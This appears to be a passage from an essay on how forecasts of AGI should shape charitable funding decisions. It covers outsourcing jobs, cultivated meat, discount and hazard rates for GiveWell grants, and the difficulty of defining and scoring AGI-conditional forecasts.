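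Even with accurate job counts, we cannot know how many jobs there would have been without AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan cites a study in which AI helped customer support workers resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. If customers then brought 15 percent more problems, employers would need as many workers as before. They would need about 9 percent fewer workers if customers brought only 5 percent more problems, and about 4 percent more workers if customers brought 20 percent more. Lower costs could attract new customers, so we cannot work out AI's effect on jobs from productivity alone.

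If Philippine employment falls in 2027, AI may be only part of the reason, because US politics could also reduce it. According to the Manila Bulletin (2025), about 75 percent of the Philippine industry's clients are in the United States, where Congress is considering a bill to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Punongbayan notes that clients might postpone expansion before any such law takes effect.

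The Philippine outsourcing industry's own forecasts include both growth and decline in jobs. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and once aimed for 2.5 million by 2028. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives the new range for 2028 as 1.85 to 2.14 million, with revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion. Revenue was about $40 billion in 2025, so revenue per worker would rise by roughly 11 or 12 percent at either end of the range. The industry appears fairly sure that its workers will become more productive, but unsure whether it will need more or fewer of them.

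A poverty funder needs to know what happens to the people who would have held those jobs. Revelio Labs finds that, in the middle-income countries it studied, only about 11 percent of call-centre workers who change jobs move to better-paid roles in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. But few of these workers are likely to be in extreme poverty. The jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, although they are an important way for women and young people to enter office work. The call-centre figures are therefore better evidence of whether a country is losing a route to growth than of how many of its people are poor today.

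Coefficient Giving has suggested a quarterly tracker of income, hours and employment in outsourcing and similar work in poorer countries. The tracker could detect falling pay even while the number of jobs is rising.

### Cheaper substitutes or cheaper chicken?

More than 23 billion animals live on factory farms, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*. In *What could AI mean for animals?* (2023), Lewis Bollard, who leads a large funder's work on farm animals, wrote that optimists think AGI will bring so much wealth, technology and moral concern that factory farming becomes obsolete, while pessimists think it may lock in current attitudes towards animals. He was pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more hopeful about the long run.

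Much of the optimism depends on cultivated meat, which companies produce by growing animal cells in steel tanks. The cells live in a nutrient liquid, and the cost of that liquid depends on two numbers:

Nutrient cost per kilogram of meat = price per litre × litres needed per kilogram

Some companies hope to pay $0.10 to $0.20 a litre for the liquid and use about 20 litres per kilogram, which comes to $2 to $4 per kilogram. AI could help find a cheaper recipe or a type of cell that grows more densely. If cells grew twice as densely, producers would need half as much liquid, and it would cost $1 to $2 per kilogram. AI could also monitor the tanks and detect a failing batch before it is lost.

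In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) examine how much AI could help develop cultivated meat over the next five years, assuming AGI does not arrive. They expect it to help design cells and nutrients, scale up the science, and match the taste and texture of meat, but doubt it will make factories much cheaper. Even in the laboratory, progress is slower than it could be because companies keep their data secret, leaving AI models little to learn from. Plant-based substitutes have fewer unsolved technical problems, which probably leaves AI less room to speed up their development.

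Farmers could also use AI to breed chickens that need less feed, detect disease early and run barns with fewer workers. Moulange and McAuliffe point out that conventional meat companies have more data, money and equipment than their new competitors, and they consider the net effect of AI on conventional meat ambiguous. Chickens already turn grain into protein efficiently, so cultivated chicken has to compete with a cheap product that may get cheaper. *Transformative AI and Animals* recommends that advocates look for strategies the meat industry can't easily copy.

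### The numbers for a forecast about animals

The most detailed public estimates of what cultivated meat costs to produce come from a May 2026 workshop of researchers and people from the industry. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026) begins with two studies whose estimates differ widely. One is about $6 a pound ($13 a kilogram), and the other is $17 to $23 a pound (roughly $37 to $51 a kilogram). Newer supplier prices suggest that the higher estimate assumed prices for amino acids, a major ingredient, that were 2 to 10 times too high. But the company behind the lower estimate closed in December 2025, which may reflect a lack of funding rather than a mistake in the study.

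Workshop participants were asked what a kilogram of cultivated chicken cells would cost to produce in 2036, and their estimates included $1, $5, $25, $60 and $100. The $25 and $60 estimates both came from people at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. American shops sell whole chickens for roughly $4 to $5 a kilogram, so the participants disagree about whether cultivated chicken will be competitive. The question didn't specify how much AI would progress by then, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI.

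| Quantity | Current evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | Estimates for 2036 from $1 to $100 a kilogram | No separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress |
| Consumer response to price | Too few products on sale to measure it well | Whether buyers eat less ordinary meat or just add a new product |
| Law | Bans in Italy and several US states; EU approval typically takes 2 to 4 years | Whether bans will spread or be lifted |
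| Number of animals | More than 23 billion on factory farms | How many there would be with and without AI |

To see why consumer response matters so much, suppose AI makes ordinary chicken 20 percent cheaper and cultivated chicken 50 percent cheaper. Suppose also that people buy 0.6 percent more ordinary chicken for each 1 percent fall in its price, and 0.2 percent less for each 1 percent fall in the price of the substitute. All these numbers are invented. As a rough approximation:

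Change in ordinary chicken sold = (0.6 × 20) − (0.2 × 50) = +2 percent

If the response to the substitute's price were 0.3 instead of 0.2, sales would fall by 3 percent instead of rising by 2 percent. For every billion chickens, that means 30 million fewer birds instead of 20 million more. If cultivated chicken were legal for only half of consumers, its effect would halve, and sales would rise by 4.5 percent even with a response of 0.3. Small changes in quantities that nobody has measured can therefore reverse the direction of the forecast.

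Even with a forecast of how many animals will be farmed, a funder wouldn't know how they will live. AI could help farms keep more birds in less space, or help inspectors detect mistreatment. Richer consumers might pay for better conditions, though many people who could afford better already choose the cheapest meat. A forecast would therefore need to estimate the number of animals in each type of farm, and a funder would have to judge how bad each type is.

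### When the law becomes the bottleneck

If AI makes research on cultivated meat much faster, regulatory approval and bans could become the main obstacles, just as trials and delivery could for new medicines. Conrad, who makes grants for alternative proteins, argues that policy and regulatory work looks more valuable in that case. Moulange and McAuliffe reach a similar conclusion and recommend preventing further bans whether or not AI speeds up research.

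Shortening approval by a year brings a product to market a year sooner, however fast the research is. AI makes work on faster approval more valuable because it raises the chance that there will be a product to approve and brings forward the date when approval matters. It also makes research grants less valuable if companies would have found the same answers with AI anyway. Bans matter even more than approval times, because a ban with no end date keeps a product out of shops however quickly scientists develop it. Bruno Cell, an Italian company at the workshop, has already had to deal with Italy's 2023 ban.

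AI could help companies prepare applications and help regulators read them. Moulange and McAuliffe see little sign that it could overturn a ban, and a product that threatened farmers' incomes might provoke more bans. People who expect AI to surpass humans at almost everything reasonably object that governments, jobs and diets would change too. That makes the forecast more uncertain, but we still can't predict whether new laws would favour animals.

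### How do the causes compare?

| | Malaria | Extreme poverty | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we measure the outcome? | Yes, though death counts are imprecise in some of the worst-affected countries | Yes, but household surveys can be years old | We can count animals, but have no agreed measure of their suffering |
| How long is the causal chain? | Long: discovery, trials, approval and delivery | Short for lost jobs, longer for effects on the poorest | Long: research, factories, approval, purchases and fewer animals |
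| Do experts agree on the direction? | Mostly, for new medicines | No | No |
| When does evidence arrive? | Years for trials, often more than a decade for deaths | Within months for jobs, years for poverty | Soon for costs and bans, but only after wide sale for effects on animals |

Poverty is the easiest of the three to monitor in the short run. If AI is replacing outsourced workers, the effect should be visible in wages and hiring long before a new malaria drug could finish its trials. But poverty in 2050 is probably harder to predict than malaria deaths, because taxes, aid and trade can reverse AI's effect on it. The median expert forecast in LEAP, which is for moderately faster growth in poorer countries, could therefore hide a serious disagreement between those who expect a boom and those who expect stagnation.

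For animals, the useful forecasts are about steps that come before any animals are spared, such as whether cultivated chicken will cost less than $5 a kilogram to produce by 2036 if AI progress is rapid, and whether its sale will be legal in the European Union. These forecasts would affect a funder's decisions about grants for research or regulatory work years before anyone could count the animals spared.

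Reducing poverty could also make animal welfare worse, because people who escape poverty usually eat more meat. If AI raises incomes in South Asia and Africa before good meat substitutes are available, the growth could lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty while adding billions of animals to factory farms.

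## How do AGI timelines change the value of a grant?

A funder can ask how long a grant's benefits will matter even without knowing whether AGI will help or harm the cause. The most direct method assumes the benefits are worth nothing once AGI arrives, because people will be either dead or too rich to need them. An analyst then multiplies each future year's benefits by the chance that AGI has not arrived by that year.

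This requires a hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within *n* years, and the hazard rate never changes, then:

Hazard rate = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

A median AGI date 37 years away implies a hazard rate of 1.9 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent for a median 18 years away and 15.9 percent for a median four years away. Like a discount rate, a hazard rate reduces a benefit's expected value by a percentage for each year of waiting, so the analyst can add the two rates as a shortcut.

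### Cook's model

Cook built a model around this idea in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*. A funder's money earns interest, and each year the funder chooses how much to spend on slow interventions and on fast ones, which in the model help only in the year they run:

Change in money = interest − fast spending − slow spending

Change in the stock of slow interventions = new ones − old ones that wear off

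Spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. The model weights the good done in each year by the chance that AGI has not arrived, and applies a separate discount for all other risks, such as catastrophes or a shortage of good opportunities. It then finds the spending plan that does the most good.

The model also includes some probability that the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends all the remaining money on fast interventions. If AGI arrives without warning, unspent money does no good. The funder therefore has more reason to keep some money back if a warning is likely.

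In Cook's first example, there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2061. The best fast interventions do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. Money grows by 5 percent a year, the other discount rate is 3 percent, and the chance of a warning is 50 percent. The second example changes only the timelines, to 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, and the best plan is to spend more on fast interventions than in the first. The second example's timelines are now close to the forecasts on Metaculus.

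A simpler calculation with the same ratios shows when the ranking changes. Suppose a slow intervention does 1 unit of good in its first year and 5 percent less each year after that, for a total of 20 units. A fast one does 5 units in its first year and nothing after that. The table applies the 3 percent discount and various hazard rates to both.

| Hazard rate | Median AGI date | Value of slow | Value of fast |
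|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 12.9 | 5 |
| 3.8% | 18 years away | 8.9 | 5 |
| 13.3% | About 5 years away | 5.0 | 5 |
| 15.9% | 4 years away | 4.5 | 5 |

With these ratios, the fast intervention is better only if the median date is less than about five years away. But the ratios are invented, and a real funder would need to know how much good the best fast interventions do. Cook argues that they probably do more good than slow ones in the first year, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same interventions did the most good both in one year and over decades.

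Cook acknowledges that the model is sensitive to its inputs, treats the non-AI discount rate crudely, and assumes that opportunities to do good never change. He built it as an illustration and only weakly endorses the resulting advice, which is to include AGI in the discount rate for slow interventions, spend a little faster, and consider preparing to fund fast interventions at short notice.

### Should funders spend sooner?

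The advice to spend faster holds even if funders find no good fast interventions. Suppose a funder invests $100 at 5 percent for a year, with a 15.9 percent chance that AGI arrives in that time and makes the money useless. The expected value of the money after a year is about $88. If the chance is 3.8 percent, the expected value is about $101, so waiting makes little difference.

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) reaches the same conclusion without a model. It argues for giving now because a donor will not be around to help anyone in 2040 if superintelligence goes horribly, and nobody will need the help so badly if it goes wonderfully. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might instead displace most human labour. Billions of people could then need assistance just as investments earn unusually high returns, and a donor who had saved could do more for them.

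Cook joined that discussion and still favoured giving faster, because he thought money would probably not be useful after AGI. But he agreed that "dumping" it at the last minute would be a bit silly, which counts against the one-year warning in his own model. A charity that distributes pain relief can't hire enough staff and find enough patients to spend ten times its usual budget within a few months.

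At least one large funder now gives AI as a reason for spending sooner. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason was that it expects other donors and its own main backer to give much more in future, so the best opportunities may be cheaper to fund now. A secondary reason was that if the AI transition goes safely, the world could become massively richer and need less aid, which favours spending a fixed pot of money faster. Coefficient Giving did not say how much of the increase was due to AI, so the grant supports the direction of Cook's argument but not any particular hazard rate.

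### Is GiveWell's discount rate too low?

GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate includes 1.4 points for unforeseen upheavals, and transformative AI would be such an event. In August 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50 percent, which implies a hazard rate of 3.8 percent a year. Adding 0.6 points for wars, pandemics and other surprises brings the allowance for upheavals to 4.4 points and the discount rate to 7 percent.

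At a 7 percent discount rate, deworming's income gains are worth 45 to 46 percent less than at 4 percent, because GiveWell assumes they begin eight years after a child takes the pills and last 40 years. A 2022 survey of 738 experts gave a later median date, 2059, which would imply a discount rate of about 5 percent and reduce the value of the gains by about a fifth.

Life-saving programmes would lose much less value than deworming. *GiveWell misuses discount rates*, a companion to this argument, plots the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's charities at different discount rates. Deworming's cost-effectiveness changes most, but the others' changes a little too, because GiveWell counts some later income for the children they save. GiveWell told one donor that it did not expect even a 10 percent rate to change its list of top charities, which does not include deworming.

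GiveWell has not published a calculation behind the 1.4 points. The figure was the judgement of one researcher, James Snowden. GiveWell later commissioned *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, in which Kudymowa and Hu tentatively recommended keeping the figure. They had low confidence in this recommendation and had spent little time on it. They noted that 1.4 points was in line with the rates of 0.1 to 2.3 percent used by related organisations. The 2.3 percent estimate covered AI along with nuclear weapons, pandemics and political instability. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used 0.225 percent for horizons of more than 25 years, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of human extinction.

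Most of these rates measure the chance of a catastrophe, so they are poor evidence about whether 1.4 points is enough to account for the possibility that AI makes people rich enough not to need deworming. The review does not settle the dispute because the two sides count different events.

In January 2026, reviewers were still treating 4 percent as GiveWell's rate. One of them favoured 4.3 percent, which Kudymowa and Hu had recommended because they expected incomes to grow slightly faster. Neither figure includes an explicit forecast of AGI.

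Other doubts have affected GiveWell's view of deworming more than AGI has. GiveWell counts only about 13 percent of the income effect measured in the Kenyan trial, because it doubts the full effect would recur. GiveWell (2025) also announced that it would gradually reduce support for deworming, partly because the programmes take a lot of staff time for their size. In Kenya, the share of people with intestinal worms fell from about 32 percent in 2012 to 6 percent in 2021–22, so continued treatment might no longer do enough good.

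### A dollar a year

Suppose a grant produces a benefit of $1 a year for 40 years, starting after ten years. Without discounting, it is worth $40.

| Discount rate | AGI assumption | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None beyond GiveWell's allowance for surprises | $13.4 |
| 7% | Median 18 years away | $6.8 |
| 20% | Median about 4 years away | $0.8 |

The last row adds a hazard rate of 15.9 percent to GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate. Adding the two is inaccurate when the hazard rate is this high. Multiplying each year's discounted benefit by the chance that AGI has not arrived by that year gives a total of only $0.5.

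The $1 in this example represents a constant percentage gain in income, which is how GiveWell measures the benefit. If incomes are growing, an extra dollar is a smaller share of income each year. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), who organised the recent evaluations of the review, report that GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate is equivalent to more than 7 percent for fixed dollar gains. Applying 4 percent to fixed dollar gains would therefore overstate their value, even before considering AGI.

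A second grant might prevent one death a year from now and another two years from now. With a hazard rate of 15.9 percent, it keeps 77 percent of its value even if AGI would have prevented both deaths as soon as it arrived. The income grant keeps about 4 percent. This difference is why short timelines seem to favour nets over deworming so strongly.

A funder who is unsure of the right discount rate should average the values at each possible rate rather than the rates. Suppose the funder thinks 4 percent and 20 percent are equally likely to be right. The values at those rates, $13.4 and $0.8, average $7.1. The value at the average rate, 12 percent, is only $2.7. The average value is higher because most of it comes from the possibility that the low rate is right. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* argues for averaging values over a range of possible rates instead of using one rate.

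### The wait between AGI and its effects

In *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a discussion about global health work on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that a funder needs to know when AI will affect the people a programme helps, not when AGI will exist. Industrialisation and computing eventually reduced poverty, but slowly and unevenly. The commenter wanted to see legal or social changes that would spread the gains before assuming AI would be different.

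The example can easily include a delay between AGI's arrival and its effects on the household. If the delay is ten years, the benefit in year 15 depends on whether AGI arrived by year 5.

The calculation so far also assumes a constant hazard rate, which does not match real forecasts. The Metaculus forecast from late October 2026 implies a hazard rate of about 18 percent a year until March 2028, 14 percent from then until November 2030, and 11 percent from then until October 2036. We would expect the rate to fall like this if forecasters disagree about how hard AGI is to build, since each year without it is evidence that it is harder. The last column of the table uses these rates and assumes 5 percent a year after 2036. All the values include GiveWell's 4 percent discount rate.

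| Delay between AGI and its effect | Constant hazard rate of 15.9% | Falling hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 | $1.7 |
| 5 years | $1.2 | $2.4 |
| 10 years | $2.9 | $3.8 |
| 20 years | $7.4 | $7.9 |
| No effect, ever | $13.4 | $13.4 |

With no delay, the falling hazard rate more than triples the value, although both columns have almost the same median date for AGI. The first benefit comes in year 11, so the value depends on the chance that AGI has not arrived by then, and the median is a poor guide to that chance.

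The length of the delay matters even more. A ten-year delay multiplies the value in the middle column by almost six, and a 20-year delay raises it above the $6.8 that the 7 percent rate gave. For the grant that prevents deaths, a delay of two years or more eliminates the AGI discount, because both children would need help before AI could provide it.

Assuming that poverty ends as soon as AGI arrives is also hard to reconcile with Metaculus' forecast that extreme poverty will persist five years after AGI. Many of the people in poverty then may not be the ones a grant helps today. Still, a funder who takes the AGI date from Metaculus and assumes no delay accepts one of the site's forecasts and rejects another.

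### How much would extra income be worth?

AGI could change poor households' incomes without making deworming worthless. For example, a worker might earn $1,000 a year, including $14 because of deworming. If AI raises all wages fourfold, the worker earns $4,000, including $56 because of deworming. The gain is still 1.4 percent of income, so in GiveWell's model it is as valuable as before. If wages stay the same but the government gives everyone $3,000 a year, the worker's income also rises to $4,000, but the $14 is now only 0.35 percent of it and is worth about a quarter as much. If the worker loses the job and gets no payment, the gain may disappear when the worker needs the money most.

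The discount rate already contains a term for growing incomes, and AI could enter the analysis there instead of as a hazard. Kudymowa and Hu write it as:

Discount for rising incomes = (η − 1) × yearly growth in income per person

η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a 1 percent raise does the same good for a rich person as for a poor one, and at higher values it does less good for the rich person. GiveWell uses an η of 1.59 to calculate its discount rate, so growth of 3 percent gives a discount of about 1.8 percent.

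The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If income per person grew that fast from now on, the formula would give about 3.5 percent. Adding the 2.3 points for GiveWell's other reasons brings the discount rate to 5.8 percent, which makes the dollar a year worth $8.8. Growth of 10 percent a year would raise the rate to 8.2 percent and lower the value to $5.3. Both values are several times the $0.8 that came from adding the hazard rate. To get a value that low, a funder has to believe that AGI will make poor people far richer than the panel's median expert expects, or that it will destroy the benefit in some other way.

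GiveWell uses η inconsistently, setting it to 1 when measuring the benefit of extra income but to 1.59 in the discount rate. Kudymowa and Hu recommend using the same number in both places, though they did not determine which. If η were 1 in both, the discount for rising incomes would be zero at any rate of growth. The overall rate would fall to 2.3 percent, and the dollar a year would be worth about $20.70. The choice of η could therefore matter more than whether AI makes incomes grow by 3 or 10 percent.

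### How much would a life saved be worth?

The hazard method treats extinction and abundance alike because both end the benefits of deworming. But extinction would cut short the life of a child saved by a bed net, while abundance might make that life longer and better.

Suppose a child saved in 2027 could expect to live another 60 years if there were no risk of extinction. The median forecast on Metaculus gives a 1 percent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. That risk would reduce the child's life expectancy by at most about 0.6 years, and a 5 percent risk would reduce it by at most three. But someone who is certain that AGI will kill everyone, and thinks it has a 15.9 percent chance of arriving each year, would expect the child to live less than six more years. So the claim that short timelines favour nets depends on extinction being unlikely.

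Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how much longer people might live if AGI goes well. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in a year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. A 5 percent chance of such a life would add 67 years to our child's life expectancy and more than double the years the net saves.

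A health funder should be wary of using this number because it rests on a guess about future medicine. A child in the DRC would also have to survive until the treatment existed and then be able to get it. Bostrom considers a smaller gain of 20 years as well, and a 5 percent chance of that would add one year to the child's expected life.

The result also depends on how we value distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 more years of life count as about 33 years, and 60 more years count as about 28. The longer life is then worth about a fifth more than the shorter one, rather than 23 times as much. GiveWell does not discount deaths averted, so it would have to decide how much weight to give years that are centuries away.

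Bostrom's approach is useful even to someone who rejects the 1,400 years, because it uses separate numbers for the risk of extinction, the yearly risk of death and the quality of life. A funder can do the same for a grant:

| After AGI | Extra income from deworming | A child saved by a net |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Lost | Only the years before AGI count |
| Wages rise greatly | Similar value if the percentage gain lasts | Full value, and more if lives lengthen |
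| Poor people receive large payments | Much less valuable | Full value, and more if lives lengthen |
| Workers lose their jobs | Lost, or more valuable if some work remains | Mostly kept, but life may be harder |
| Little changes for poor people | Full value | Full value |

With a single hazard rate, every row would count as a total loss. Separate rows require more forecasts, but the funder can then see which disagreements matter. Two people who expect AGI on the same date could value deworming very differently because one expects higher wages and the other expects government payments.

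Funders have not yet agreed on how to fill in such a table. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving offered up to $100,000 for research on how cost-effectiveness analyses should change if AI is transformative. It suggested that health might deserve a significantly different weight relative to income.

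## Can forecasts that assume AGI be tested and improved?

A funder who separates the possible outcomes of AGI needs a forecast for each one, and has to decide how far to trust each forecast. Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained. Someone who forecasts infectious disease five years after AGI may wait decades for an answer, and people may still disagree then about whether AGI has arrived.

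### When has AGI arrived?

We can score a conditional forecast only if we can tell whether its condition came true. Metaculus uses a list of tests for AGI, and the Manifold betting market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. A single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to show that it is a machine. It must also do well on exam questions and programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car.

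A list like this should eventually give a clear answer, but the date may be wrong for a particular cause. Suppose AI can do all the work of a vaccine researcher in 2028, but no system can build the model car until 2032. "Five years after AGI" would then mean 2037, when vaccine research would have had nine years of help instead of five. The date also depends heavily on the choice of tests. Metaculus has another question, about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and a median date of September 2027, about three years earlier than the median for general AI.

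The forecast date of AGI also keeps moving. In late 2025 the median on Metaculus was June 2033, and a year later it was November 2030. This moved "five years after AGI" from mid-2038 to late 2035. Unless forecasters also came to expect more from AI, the earlier date should have raised the forecast death rate from infectious disease, but that forecast hardly changed. A question about a fixed year would have avoided this confusion over shifting dates.

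Some forecasting projects rely on a person's judgement instead. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one of the tournament's questions depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. This question will be easy to settle, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

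A question with a measured threshold can be resolved without relying on anyone's opinion. The tournament also included a question about whether world output in some year would be more than 15 percent above its highest earlier level. Comparing output with the earlier peak, rather than just the previous year, avoids counting an ordinary recovery from a war or pandemic as an AI boom.

| What settles the question | Example | Main weakness |
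|---|---|---|
| A list of tests | Metaculus: conversation, exams, programming and a model car | One irrelevant test can delay the date by years |
| One person's judgement | The 2022 tournament: Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Forecasters must also predict Bostrom's opinion |
| A panel's choice of scenario | LEAP: the description that best matches December 2030 | Panelists can picture different AI from the same words |
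| A measured threshold | World output more than 15% above its earlier peak | AI may change medicine long before the economy gets there |

For a malaria funder, a threshold specific to malaria would be more useful than any of these. A forecast could assume, for example, that at least ten AI-designed malaria drugs or vaccines enter Phase II trials in 2030. Anyone could check this in a trial registry, and it would not matter whether the systems that designed the products counted as AGI. But such a threshold leaves out the other ways AI could affect malaria, such as through faster economic growth or cuts in aid. A funder who cares about those would need a separate condition for each, which would quickly increase the number of forecasts.

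### Correlation and cause

Even if AGI were perfectly defined, a conditional forecast would describe what tends to accompany AI progress, whether or not AI causes it. The invented example below has two kinds of world. In one, countries are peaceful and rich enough to spend heavily on both computing and health care. In the other, wars and trade disputes hold back both AI and health care. AI has no effect on malaria in either world.

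| | Peaceful, richer world | Troubled world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of fast AI progress | 60% | 20% |
| Malaria deaths in 2035, with or without fast AI | 300,000 | 500,000 |

There is a 30 percent chance of a peaceful world with fast AI and a 10 percent chance of a troubled world with fast AI. If AI progress is fast, the odds are therefore three to one that the world is peaceful, and a good forecaster expects:

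(0.75 × 300,000) + (0.25 × 500,000) = 350,000 deaths

If progress is not fast, the chance of a peaceful world is only one in three, and the forecast is about 433,000 deaths. The two forecasts differ by 83,000, even though AI has not saved any lives. Both forecasts are correct, but the difference between them is not the effect of AI.

The correlation is enough for some purposes, such as planning. A funder estimating how many people will need nets in 2035 can treat fast AI progress as a sign of a peaceful world and plan for 350,000 deaths. But the funder should drop that forecast as soon as better information arrives. If wars spread despite fast AI progress, the right number is 500,000. Paying to speed up AI in the hope of saving 83,000 people would not save anyone.

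One way to isolate a cause is to assign the treatment at random, as in a clinical trial. Suppose a funder has 40 trial sites and AI software that finds suitable patients. If managers choose which sites get the software, the best-run ones may get it first, and forecasters would rightly predict faster enrolment there even if the software were useless. So the funder chooses the sites by lot and tells the forecasters beforehand that it will do so. Any difference between their forecasts for sites with and without the software must then come from what they expect the software to do.

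A funder could also make only some of its choices by lottery and cancel the forecasts about the rest. If the lottery decided 5 percent of cases, the funder would need to pay about 20 times the usual amount for each forecast that counts, or forecasters would have much less reason to work hard.

Researchers can't randomize whether the world gets AGI, so randomized experiments can only test current AI on individual steps, such as enrolling patients or preparing an application to a regulator. These experiments are still worth running because they would produce results within months. But I don't expect us to learn much about an economy in which AI does most of the work from an experiment with patient-finding software.

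For AGI itself, forecasters can write down a causal model. They list the things that could affect both AI progress and deaths, and forecast deaths with and without fast AI in each kind of world. They then average the differences:

Effect of fast AI = sum over kinds of world of [probability × (deaths with fast AI − deaths without it)]

In the example this is 0.5 × (300,000 − 300,000) + 0.5 × (500,000 − 500,000), or zero, which is correct.

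The method requires four forecasts of deaths instead of the simple comparison's two, and it works only if the list of common causes is complete. Forecasters also have to be careful about what they hold constant. If AI saves lives partly by making poor countries richer, a model that compared only worlds with the same incomes in 2035 would mistakenly exclude that benefit. Holding incomes in 2026 constant is fine, because later AI progress cannot change them. These are judgements about how the world works, so a causal model doesn't remove experts' disagreement about AI's effects, but it does show which causal link they disagree about.

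### Scoring forecasts for 2050

Forecasting contests normally pay people for accuracy, which is difficult when the answer is decades away. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a project that began in 2022 and covers 30 measures of human progress, including deaths from infectious disease, child mortality and the number of chickens killed for meat. Forecasters predicted each measure for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts of 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later years, it offered $4,000 for good comments, which was a sensible compromise, although someone can write a persuasive comment and still make a bad forecast.

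Testing forecasts by waiting for outcomes is slow, even for questions about the near future. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, only 69 had clear answers.

Reciprocal scoring is a way to pay forecasters without waiting. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues proposed it in 2021. To forecast malaria deaths in the DRC in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, it would work like this:

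1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot talk to each other.
2. Every forecaster estimates the number of deaths.
3. The organisers pay each forecaster according to how close the estimate is to the median of the other group.

If you believe the other group is skilled and trying hard, you should expect its median to be near the truth. Your best guess about the median is then your best guess about the number of deaths, so you have a reason to research the question and answer honestly. Karger and his colleagues tested this on questions that would soon have answers, and found that forecasters paid for matching others were about as accurate as those paid for being right.

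This is encouraging, but the method can't correct an error that both groups share, and AGI is a subject on which a whole profession might be wrong and one person right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, as early as it did, in July 2025. Under ordinary scoring, a superforecaster who believed the chance was 40 percent and said so would eventually have done much better than the others. Under reciprocal scoring against other superforecasters, the same answer would have missed the target by almost 38 percentage points, and the best-scoring answer would have been 2.3 percent.

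The result also depends on which group's median is used. A forecaster would put the chance of Bostrom's announcement near 1 percent if rewarded for matching superforecasters, and near 9 percent if rewarded for matching experts. Discussion does not necessarily bring such groups closer together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the tournament's experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

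A funder who used reciprocal scoring for malaria could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by choosing groups that know different things, such as Congolese health officials and AI engineers, who probably won't make all the same errors. It would also help to include some questions that resolve within a year or two and score those against what happens. If both groups are badly wrong about 2028, the funder should give less weight to their agreement about 2050.

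### How good is the record?

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and the table shows the probability forecasters had given to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
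| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more severely. The four results are not independent, because they all come from the same unexpectedly rapid improvement in language models, so they are in effect one large error.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated progress, so a funder who added a few years of progress to every technology forecast would make some of them worse. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60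 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

So the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. It isn't clear that they understood AI much better. Across all the questions, experts in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

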